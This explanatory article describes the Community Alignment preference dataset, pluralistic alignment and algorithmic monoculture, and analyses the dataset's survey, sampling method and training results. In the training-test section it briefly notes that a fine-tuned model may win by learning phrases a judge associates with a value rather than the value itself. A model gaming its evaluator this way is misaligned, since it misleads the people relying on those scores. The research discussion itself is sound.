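# The Community Alignment dataset: preference data for pluralistic AI alignment

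## Preference data, pluralistic alignment and algorithmic monoculture

Community Alignment is an open dataset of choices that people made between chatbot answers. A team led from FAIR, Meta's AI research group, built it to help developers serve users whose values differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released it in July 2025 with a preprint, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The dataset then held almost 200,000 choices by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The enlarged version that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has 233,319. They also argue that language models ordinarily give such similar answers that people's choices between them reveal little about how people differ.

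### How preference data train a model

For each prompt in a preference dataset, a language model generates a candidate set, usually two to four answers, and an annotator picks the one they like best. Each pick is one comparison. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One candidate might offer comfort based on the user's faith, and another might remind the user that healing takes time.

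Nobody can put every answer a model produces during training in front of a person, so developers fit a reward model that predicts what people would choose. It is typically a language model with one extra layer, which turns the internal representation of a whole answer into a single number, the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most preference tuning relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that ties rewards to choices:

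$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers to a prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

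Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. Some methods tune the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The most common of these, direct preference optimization, still uses the same formula.

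The formula allows for inconsistency in people's choices but has no term for differences between people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. In an invented population, 60 of every 100 people choose the secular reply to the grieving user nine times out of ten, and the other 40 choose the spiritual reply nine times out of ten. The secular reply wins 58% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so the fitted reward gap is about 0.32 and the model predicts that each person has a 58% chance of preferring it. The true figure is 90% for one group and 10% for the other. A chatbot that maximizes this reward gives everyone the secular reply.

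Fitting one reward to people who disagree is in effect an election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on moral judgements about humanitarian aid, notes that Borda count can rank first an option that harms a minority, and that its ordering of two options can depend on a third. The paper also warns that a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

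The dependence on a third option matters a good deal for anyone who collects preference data, because whoever chooses the candidate replies has some influence over which one wins, even with the same voters. Suppose the same 100 people now choose consistently, and a clumsy spiritual reply is added to the other two. The 60 rank the secular reply first, the polished spiritual reply second and the clumsy one last. The 40 rank the polished spiritual reply first, the clumsy one second and the secular reply last. If every pair comes up equally often, the secular reply beats each rival 60% of the time. The polished spiritual reply beats the secular one 40% of the time and the clumsy one always, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward although most people prefer the secular reply. Without the clumsy reply, the secular reply gets the higher reward.

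A compromise reward may not maximize average satisfaction either. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons* credits Gölz and colleagues with showing that Bradley–Terry alignment can fail to do so when preferences vary. This is probably partly because a choice between two answers gives little information about how much the annotator cared, and developers commonly discard strength ratings even when they have them. Collecting more pairs may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

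### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that preference tuning fits models to an "average" human and discards informative variation. They defined three ways a model might be pluralistic. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

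An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide which answers meet this standard, and deciding badly produces false balance.

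A *steerable* model adopts a perspective when the user or developer specifies one. For example, if it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should consistently reason about car-free streets from that priority. A broad label, such as a nationality, can lead the model to stereotype the people it covers.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as some population does. If half the city favours broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions over many runs. This is useful for piloting a survey but less obviously useful for a general chatbot, since it is unclear whose distribution a product like ChatGPT should match. A model can also match the overall distribution and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equal groups, one choosing an option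 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two rates. The model matches the overall rate of 50% exactly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

Sorensen (2025) reports in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that current instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to follow requests, makes models less steerable and worse at matching distributions. Researchers have focused mostly on these two forms of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by aim and reference population, counting a study more than once if it tested several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 were for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism.

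Two related approaches are personalization and social choice. Personalization fits a model to an individual user. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish it from pluralistic alignment because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population. Social choice is the study of rules for combining conflicting preferences into one decision. Here it means choosing such a rule deliberately instead of defaulting to the Borda count implicit in the training formula.

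Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that all of these approaches depend on learning how preferences differ. If the model that writes candidate replies to the grieving user almost never produces a spiritual one, annotators choose between two secular replies. Religious and secular annotators both pick the better-worded reply, so their records look the same. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because the data still don't show how either group would have chosen between a spiritual and a secular reply. Pollsters have long known that the options on a questionnaire shape the opinions they record. Zhang and colleagues argue that work on preference data has largely overlooked this effect, even though the options there come from language models with their own biases.

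The premise is hard to deny for personalization, social choice and any distributional method that learns from comparisons, because they all use recorded differences as input. It applies less clearly to Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could survey people for their own answers and group them, or write out the reasonable answers by hand, and neither requires anyone to choose between model outputs. A developer can also steer a model by describing a perspective in the prompt. But checking whether the people described would recognize themselves in the result requires evidence from those people, and if that evidence consists of choices between near-identical answers, the same problem arises.

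### Algorithmic monoculture

The phrase "algorithmic monoculture" in the paper's title comes from research on hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The familiar worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that grows one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

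In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, whose errors have already affected the first hire. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm hires the top remaining candidate on its own evaluator's list. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to adopt the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both kept their evaluators.

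Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to include systems that are similar but not identical because they share training data or an underlying model. They also shifted the focus from firms to applicants, studying outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result everywhere. They measured it by dividing the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three companies each reject half of all applicants and their decisions are independent, one applicant in eight would be rejected by all three. If one in four is rejected by all three, the measure is 2.

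In their experiments, shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. Companies that build on the same foundation model therefore do not necessarily end up with the same behaviour, and whether chatbots do has to be measured. The moral objection behind this work comes from Creel and Hellman. As *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarizes it, shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high.

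Zhang and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" even more loosely. They mean that many language models produce the same outcomes, in this case answers that lean towards the same values, as their survey of 21 models found. They do not claim that the models run on one algorithm. A user who would have liked a different kind of answer doesn't lose a job or a loan, but fails to get that answer from one company's model and then from the next.

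Objections to monoculture in hiring do not automatically carry over to this sense, and some may not hold even in hiring. Raghavan has since re-examined them with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), and they conclude that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose. They reject the complaint about exclusion because, with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They find that arguments about agency, meaning people's power to improve their own prospects, point in both directions, but that arguments about information are stronger, because several independent algorithms can pool more knowledge than a single one of equal quality and also explore more.

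The rebuttal on exclusion depends on scarcity, and chatbot answers are not scarce. When one firm hires the top candidate, the others have to move down the list, but a secular reply to one mourner does not make the next model more likely to give a spiritual one. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar case, in which every film festival can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more people. They expect competition to reduce the effect, since a festival that copies the others loses its audience. AI companies may face similar pressure, though if so it had not shown up in the values of the 21 models. Exclusion from a default answer is also milder than exclusion from work, because a user can ask for a religious reply and may well get one. So the objection has some force for chatbots, mainly for people who do not think to ask, or who would rather not explain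 their beliefs to get a suitable answer.

The argument from pooled knowledge applies poorly here because it assumes that some candidates are objectively better than others and that independent judges err in different directions. Those assumptions may suit factual questions, but tasks such as consoling a stranger have no single best answer.

The hiring literature comes closest to the problem of preference data in its work on exploration. Hedden and Raghavan model exploration as a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Players who always choose the machine that looks best so far may abandon a good one after an unlucky start. Over a long enough run, this happens more often when all players share one record of results than when separate groups keep their own. A kind of answer that never enters a candidate set is like a machine that nobody plays. Players with varied tastes can supply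 the missing exploration without meaning to, but annotators cannot, however varied their tastes, because they choose only among the answers the model gives them.

According to the same analysis, a monoculture can explore well if its designers make it do so. Community Alignment applies a similar approach to a single model through negatively correlated (NC) sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a candidate set makes another of that kind less likely. Ordinary temperature sampling draws each answer independently, with a setting that controls how random the wording is.

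### Two dimensions of values

Any claim that candidate answers are too alike should specify how they are alike. Zhang and colleagues mostly use two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey using factor analysis. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying scales that account for how answers to many questions vary together.

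One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. People with secular-rational values place less weight on these and more on reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have little trust in others and to be wary of outsiders, while those with self-expression values favour environmental protection, tolerance of minorities, gender equality and a say in political and economic decisions.

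Zhang and colleagues translated these dimensions into replies to ordinary requests. For a request to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the secular-rational reply emphasizes the democratization of information and the traditional reply emphasizes the power of collaboration. For a request for ideas for redecorating a living room, the self-expression reply focuses on personal style and the survival reply on practicality and durability. These replies only faintly reflect the values that the dimensions were built to measure. The World Values Survey questions behind them include how important God is in a person's life and whether abortion is ever justifiable, and a preference for durable furniture reveals very little about a person's views on such matters or their trust in foreigners.

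## The survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues argue that people want chatbot answers expressing a wide range of values and that models supply only part of that range. To test this, they put the same everyday requests to 15,000 survey respondents and 21 language models. A separate group of 3,603 paid annotators made Community Alignment, which does not include the survey respondents' choices.

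### The survey

The work began with a pilot on Remesh, a platform where people write free-form answers and vote on each other's. About 200 people in each of the five countries judged ready-made answers to ten prompts, and could describe a better one if nothing suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the answer they wanted, and the researchers labelled the values each text reflected. The pilot covered four dimensions: views on gender roles and family, individualism versus collectivism, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, so they make up 70% of the main survey. The pilot samples were small and unrepresentative, but the pilot was the only stage of the survey work where people could say what they wanted in their own words.

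The main survey used 60 prompts, ranging from travel plans and party ideas to "Help me talk to my mom". Each prompt came with four answers of two or three sentences, all written by Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was the model's default response when asked only for a short answer. To get the other three, the researchers asked the model for several perspectives on one value dimension and chose among them by hand, normally taking one from each end of the dimension and a balanced one. For example, on how mitochondria became part of human cells, the traditional answer credits a "divine hand", the secular-rational answer describes early cells engulfing bacteria, and the balanced answer praises the power of evolution.

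The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matching the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race as well. Each respondent saw 20 of the 60 prompts, chosen at random, and picked one answer to each. Professionals translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India, half the respondents read it in Hindi and half in English.

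A secular-rational or self-expression choice scores 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A respondent's position on each axis is the average of these scores. The main analysis leaves out prompts where the respondent chose the default response. For example, someone might see six prompts on the traditional to secular-rational axis and choose the default on three. If they choose two secular-rational responses and one balanced response on the others, their score is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83.

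Scored this way, respondents in every country vary widely. Most are near the middle, but a substantial share falls in each of the four quadrants formed by the two axes. The countries hardly differ, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the variation between societies in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that requests for dinner ideas and productivity tips are too everyday and apolitical to reveal national differences.

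### Placing the models on the same axes

Researchers have often tested the values of language models by giving them questionnaires written for people. But Röttger and colleagues had shown that a model's questionnaire answers often fail to match the values in its ordinary writing. Citing that result, Zhang and colleagues had each of the 21 models write 20 answers of its own to every prompt, at a temperature of 1.

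OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each model answer with the balanced answer that respondents had seen and judged which was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, depending on the prompt. The tested model scored 1 if its answer was more secular-rational and 0 if it was more traditional. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the one with higher confidence counted, and if confidence was equal, the model scored 0.5. On the hand-labelled survey answers, GPT-4o was right 80 to 84% of the time on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 88 to 91% of the time on the self-expression axis, depending on the language.

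In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely within the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they mostly stayed there, with more scatter. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect on the values expressed.

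The scores are not quite comparable between models and people. A respondent could choose the balanced answer and score 0.5, but the judge nearly always had to put a model's answer on one side or the other. An answer only slightly more self-expressive than the balanced one therefore counts as fully self-expressive. This probably affects the results, because when the researchers labelled Llama's default responses to the 24 survival to self-expression prompts by hand, they marked only four as self-expression. Eight were balanced, two were survival, and the rest had a label from another dimension or none. Such a model could still score well above 0.5 if the judge found most of its answers a little more self-expressive than the balanced ones. The scores are therefore more reliable for showing which way the models lean than how far.

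### The 41% figure and the popular default

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the share of human scores at or above both minimums. If the minimums were 0.5 and 0.6, a respondent who scored 1 on both axes would count as aligned, even if no model scored close to 1 on both.

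The figure therefore does not measure how often people like what models write. The survey has more direct evidence on that for one model, because its default response was among the four options. Respondents chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. In the United States, the three curated answers averaged 13% each.

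The researchers dropped these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave respondents two options at that end of the axis and only one at the other. The hand labels support this better for the traditional to secular-rational axis, where at least 13 of the 18 defaults are marked secular-rational, than for the survival to self-expression axis, where four of 24 are marked self-expression. When the researchers put the default choices back in, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant part of the population in every country still came out on the survival side, and the traditional to secular-rational axis stayed balanced.

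Dropping the default response also removes most of what Americans chose and leaves some odd comparisons. For a user who wants keyboard shortcuts, the default response lists six. The survival answer has three and a warning not to waste time, while the self-expression answer has none and includes a question about what kind of workflow the user would like to create. Someone may pick the survival answer over the self-expression one just because it contains shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have judged answers on grounds other than values and might have applied different criteria to their own prompts.

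### How much of the spread could be chance

Dropping the default also has the drawback of leaving very few choices per person. The paper does not estimate how widely scores would spread by chance alone, but a rough calculation is possible.

Of the 60 prompts, 18 concern the traditional to secular-rational axis and 24 the survival to self-expression axis. A respondent who sees 20 prompts therefore gets about six of the first kind and eight of the second. If Americans picked the default equally often on both, about 2.3 and 3.1 choices are left. Now suppose that people have no stable values at all and pick at random among the three curated answers. The standard deviation of a single choice is

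$$\sqrt{\frac{(0-0.5)^2 + (0.5-0.5)^2 + (1-0.5)^2}{3}} \approx 0.41$$

and the standard deviation of an average of three such choices is $0.41/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.24. That is a wide spread on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The true figure would be slightly higher, because some respondents have just one or two choices left.

People choosing at random would produce the main features of the human results. Their most common score would be 0.5, about 14% would fall inside each of the four quadrants, and results would be similar in every country. Chance could also produce a figure close to the 41%. If the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5 on both axes, 40% of random choosers would score at or above them. This match may well be a coincidence, because three choices allow only seven possible scores, and the share would fall to 14% if the lowest model scores were just above 0.5.

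A wide spread of scores is weak evidence that people differ along these axes when each score rests on about three choices, though respondents surely did not choose at random and the pilot gives some reason to think that people do differ. A better test would be to split each person's prompts into two halves and check whether those who look traditional on one half also look traditional on the other. The result would be noisy for any one person, but 15,000 people should be enough to show an overall correlation if there is one. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Comparing countries would also help. Indians chose the default less often, which leaves about four choices on one axis and five on the other, so chance alone would give them a spread of roughly 0.2 on each axis, narrower than that of Americans.

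The models' scores average many more answers than people's do, because each run covers all 18 or 24 prompts. A model whose scores were random in the same way would have a standard deviation of only about 0.10 on the first axis and 0.08 on the second. A chart that shows a tight cluster of models beside a broad cloud of people therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

Averaging cannot explain where the cluster sits, though. Neutral models would bunch around 0.5, but in English all 21 lean the same way on both axes. A biased judge is also an unlikely explanation, because the same judge placed some Hindi answers on the opposite side and was about as accurate on the labelled Hindi answers as on the English ones. The finding that the models lean to one side therefore holds up against these objections. The survey has not established that people differ widely in the values they want from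 everyday answers, though this is plausible. Community Alignment's annotators made far more choices each, so their data are better suited to the question.

Zhang and colleagues chose two broad, well-known axes because a preference dataset that cannot record even these fails a minimum requirement. They do not claim that the axes capture everything people care about. This is a good answer to the objection that other values matter too, but it depends on preferences varying along these axes, and the evidence for that is less secure. The researchers also advise against reading much into small differences between models in the judge's results. They add that in their later training experiments the same judge both labels the data and scores the results, so its mistakes do not affect whether a model can learn the judge's preferences. That is reasonable for those experiments, but the positions of the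 21 models depend directly on the judge's accuracy.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newer ones. Later studies cover newer models but address somewhat different questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 World Values Survey questions to test whether naming a country in the prompt moves the answers of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, towards that country's. A model that can be steered this way may still have a one-sided default. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) places models on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes using scenarios built from ten of the survey's value markers. Because the scenarios are based on those markers, the scores should be closer to what the axes originally meant, but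 they reveal less about the models' everyday answers.

Most of the debate has been about whether models give similar answers, whatever values those answers express. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers. In their best-known example, they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

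Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and the weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. The researchers conclude that there is one dominant idea with a long tail of rarer ones, not two clusters. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, since on some measures it produced the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

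Their more general criticism is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues scored how close two answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are typically around 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so they will score higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown how much of this convergence is peculiar to models.

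Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of human data, but their respondents chose among answers while the models wrote their own. A fair test of whether people vary more than models would have both do the same task. The pilot on Remesh came closest, since for some prompts people wrote the answers they wanted.

None of these later studies repeats the value test on current models, and a shared tendency to use river metaphors doesn't show whether a model leans secular or traditional. The studies do offer evidence on how to make answers less similar. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, partly because min-p sampling, a different way of choosing words at random, removed little of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity, and they found that changing the prompt reliably does. Models already produced the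 rarer metaphors without special instructions, so a prompt only had to make them more frequent.

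## How the dataset was collected

Zhang and colleagues needed candidate sets in which people with different values would prefer different answers. Drawing more answers from the same model is a poor way to get them. Suppose 4% of a model's answers to everyday requests express traditional values. The chance that four independent draws include at least one such answer is

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15$$

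so about 85 of every 100 candidate sets contain no traditional answer at all. Raising the chance to 60% would take 23 draws, far more than an annotator could reasonably read for each prompt. Drawing from several models doesn't help if they all write traditional answers equally rarely.

### Negatively correlated sampling

In NC sampling, the answers are not drawn independently. Zhang and colleagues use a short instruction to have one model write four answers representing diverse values in a single output. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so the first answer influences the second, and the instruction makes repetition less likely. The instruction does not mention the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions or any particular value.

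The paper illustrates the difference with the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered it four times independently, every reply offered to discuss either the neglected task or something else, and three used the phrase "all ears". With NC sampling, one reply offers a distraction, another asks about the task and suggests splitting it into smaller pieces, a third recommends rest and perhaps meditation, and the last proposes enjoying the moment without worrying about productivity. Someone with a strict work ethic would probably prefer a different one of these replies than someone who thinks people work too much.

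None of these replies mentions religion, family or authority, so although the set is more varied, it does not clearly cover the traditional end of the first axis. Zhang and colleagues note that NC sampling often brings in values that do not fit neatly on either axis. NC sampling also works better with some models than others. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's four NC replies to the same prompt all agree to chat and mostly praise taking a break.

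When chat models generated candidate responses independently, only 20 to 40% of the candidate sets for the survey's everyday prompts included a response expressing traditional values, and responses expressing survival values were about as rare. Negatively correlated (NC) sampling improved coverage of both, as well as of secular-rational and self-expression values.

Besides spreading the existing kinds of answer across more sets, asking for diverse values may make rare kinds more common overall, which suits the purpose of showing them to people. Either way, the range of answers in Community Alignment depends heavily on what one Llama model produces when asked for "diverse values".

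Other researchers have found that asking for several answers at once increases variety. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school maths problems, which have one right answer but several routes to it. When the model Qwen3-14B listed its solutions in one output instead of writing them independently, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 38% to 70%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. The accuracy of one of the smaller models fell further, from 89% to 73%. The lists were also shorter than the sets of independent solutions, which leaves less room for repetition and probably inflates the gain in variety. However, solutions written one at a time, with the earlier ones included in the prompt, were also much more varied than independent ones, and those sets were about as long as the independent sets.

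The instruction's simplicity does not seem to be a serious weakness either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all possible answers did about as well as verbalized sampling, a newer technique that prompts a model to list answers along with their probabilities. Neither of these studies measured values, though.

### The training test

More varied candidate sets are only useful if a model can learn more from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts of PRISM, the closest predecessor of Community Alignment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, with a focus on controversial and value-laden subjects. These were mostly older models than the 21 in the survey. The researchers used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the training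 data:

- four answers drawn independently from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at a temperature of 1;
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from its 21 models at the same temperature;
- four answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with NC sampling.

GPT-4o, rather than people, made the choices in this test. It played an annotator who always wants one particular value, such as traditional values. It compared the answers in each candidate set two at a time, in both orders, and the answer with the best overall record counted as its choice. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o was 85.8% accurate on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 78.3% accurate on the survival to self-expression axis.

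They then tried to move two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, towards each value in four ways:

- *Prompt steering* leaves the model unchanged and puts ten training prompts with their chosen answers in its instructions.
- *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.
- *Direct preference optimization (DPO)* trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains, this needs no reinforcement learning.
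- *Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)* is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to a prompt, the judge scores each against an answer from the dataset, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

DPO and GRPO both started from the model that SFT had produced. The result of each run is a win rate, based on how often the judge finds the adapted model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means that the training made no difference. For the 8B model, DPO gave these win rates:

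| Target value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Survival | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |
| Secular-rational | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |
| Self-expression | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |

Training on independent draws from one model had almost no effect for three of the four values. Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but NC sampling with a single model helped far more. NC sampling also improved results for the values that models already favour. Even a model that is being trained to become more secular can learn little from four answers that are all mildly secular, because they are too similar.

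Zhang and colleagues say the standard methods fail to learn these preferences from independently drawn candidates. This fits most of the results but is too strong for self-expression, where DPO reached 0.676 without NC sampling.

They also say NC sampling improves results for every method and value, but there is at least one exception. When they used prompt steering to move the 8B model towards survival values, the win rate was 0.428 with NC examples and 0.494 with PRISM's original answers. Both are below 0.5, so both sets of examples moved the model slightly away from survival values, and the NC examples moved it further. Gains for secular-rational values were often small. For example, SFT on NC data reached a win rate of only 0.570 with the 8B model and 0.553 with the 70B model.

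The GRPO results need more caution because the training settings differed between datasets. GRPO includes a KL penalty, which limits how far a model drifts from its starting behaviour. For survival values, the researchers set this penalty at 0.4 on both independently drawn datasets but at 0.1 or 0.05 on NC data. A higher penalty lets the model change less, so part of the apparent advantage of NC sampling could come from this setting. The researchers used the higher penalty because, with lower ones, models trained on PRISM's original answers collapsed into replying "no" to almost everything.

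NC sampling still had higher win rates in the few comparisons that used the same penalty. With the penalty at 0.1, the 8B model's win rate for traditional values was 0.512 on independent draws from one model and 0.827 on NC data. With the penalty at 0.4, the 70B model's win rate for self-expression was 0.433 on independent draws and 0.637 on NC data. The DPO results for the 8B model don't have this problem, since the equivalent setting was the same throughout.

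GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results. The researchers argue that a model should be able to learn the judge's preferences even if the judge is sometimes wrong about values. This defends the negative result well but is less convincing for the positive one, since a model could win by learning phrases that the judge associates with a value. For example, after SFT on NC data for secular-rational values, the 8B model began its answer to a question about organic food with "From a scientific perspective", which a person with secular values might not like.

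The researchers consider the positive result weaker than the negative one, because success on two dimensions doesn't show that NC sampling helps with the many other ways people differ. They expect later work with Community Alignment to provide the most meaningful test. These win rates measure only values, so it would also be useful to know whether the adapted models were still as helpful.

### Collecting the comparisons

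Human annotators made the choices in Community Alignment. A data-labelling company recruited them in the five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They worked in two waves in 2025, from 10 April to 5 May and from 19 September to 7 October. The second wave was meant to reach groups that the first had missed.

Annotators were told to rely on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Companies that collect preference data often give annotators a rubric defining a good answer instead. Each conversation had two to four turns, and in each turn the annotator read four answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and chose one. In the first turn, three answers came from NC sampling and the fourth was a default response, for which the model was asked only to be brief while still answering fully. In later turns, all four came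 from NC sampling.

The NC instruction was similar to the one in the training test, but it also required each answer to be self-contained and to avoid openings such as "From Y perspective". This should have made it harder to choose an answer by its label alone, although the model may not always have complied.

Annotators began with prepared prompts and then wrote their own. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the 1,146 prepared prompts in English, and professionals translated them. The prompts cover writing, general knowledge, recommendations, life advice, planning and curiosity about AI. Because many early drafts were too generic, the researchers had the model add details to some kinds of request. For instance, a request for help with a company culture statement might specify a chain of luxury hair salons. The instructions for generating prompts ruled out politics, physical and mental health,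 human rights, hate speech and several other sensitive subjects.

When annotators wrote their own prompts, the researchers used PRISM's wording to ask them to raise something important to them or representative of their values. Suggested topics included religion, politics, family and work. These conversations are therefore likely to be more personal and contentious than ordinary chatbot use.

Of the 90,256 conversations, 62,295 (69%) open with a prepared prompt. That is roughly 11 conversations per prompt in each language, so researchers can compare how different people responded to the same request. The other 27,961 open with an annotator's own prompt, which usually no other annotator used. If a Catholic and an atheist each ask about religion in their own words, they choose between different answers to different questions, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in their choices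 comes from their beliefs. The dataset's best evidence of disagreement therefore comes from the prepared prompts, which cover the subjects where people probably disagree least.

### Quality checks

Before the main collection, every annotator completed ten multi-turn training tasks. About 9% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay for a school science project, and the irrelevant answers concern a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two or more of these tests were excluded.

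Annotators also had to explain each choice during training. Reviewers rated the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. The researchers organized annotators into groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could start the main collection only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and reviewers rated at least 85% of its explanations medium or high.

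During the main collection, annotators explained some of their choices, and reviewers continued to audit them. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have written them with AI. In total, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple checks.

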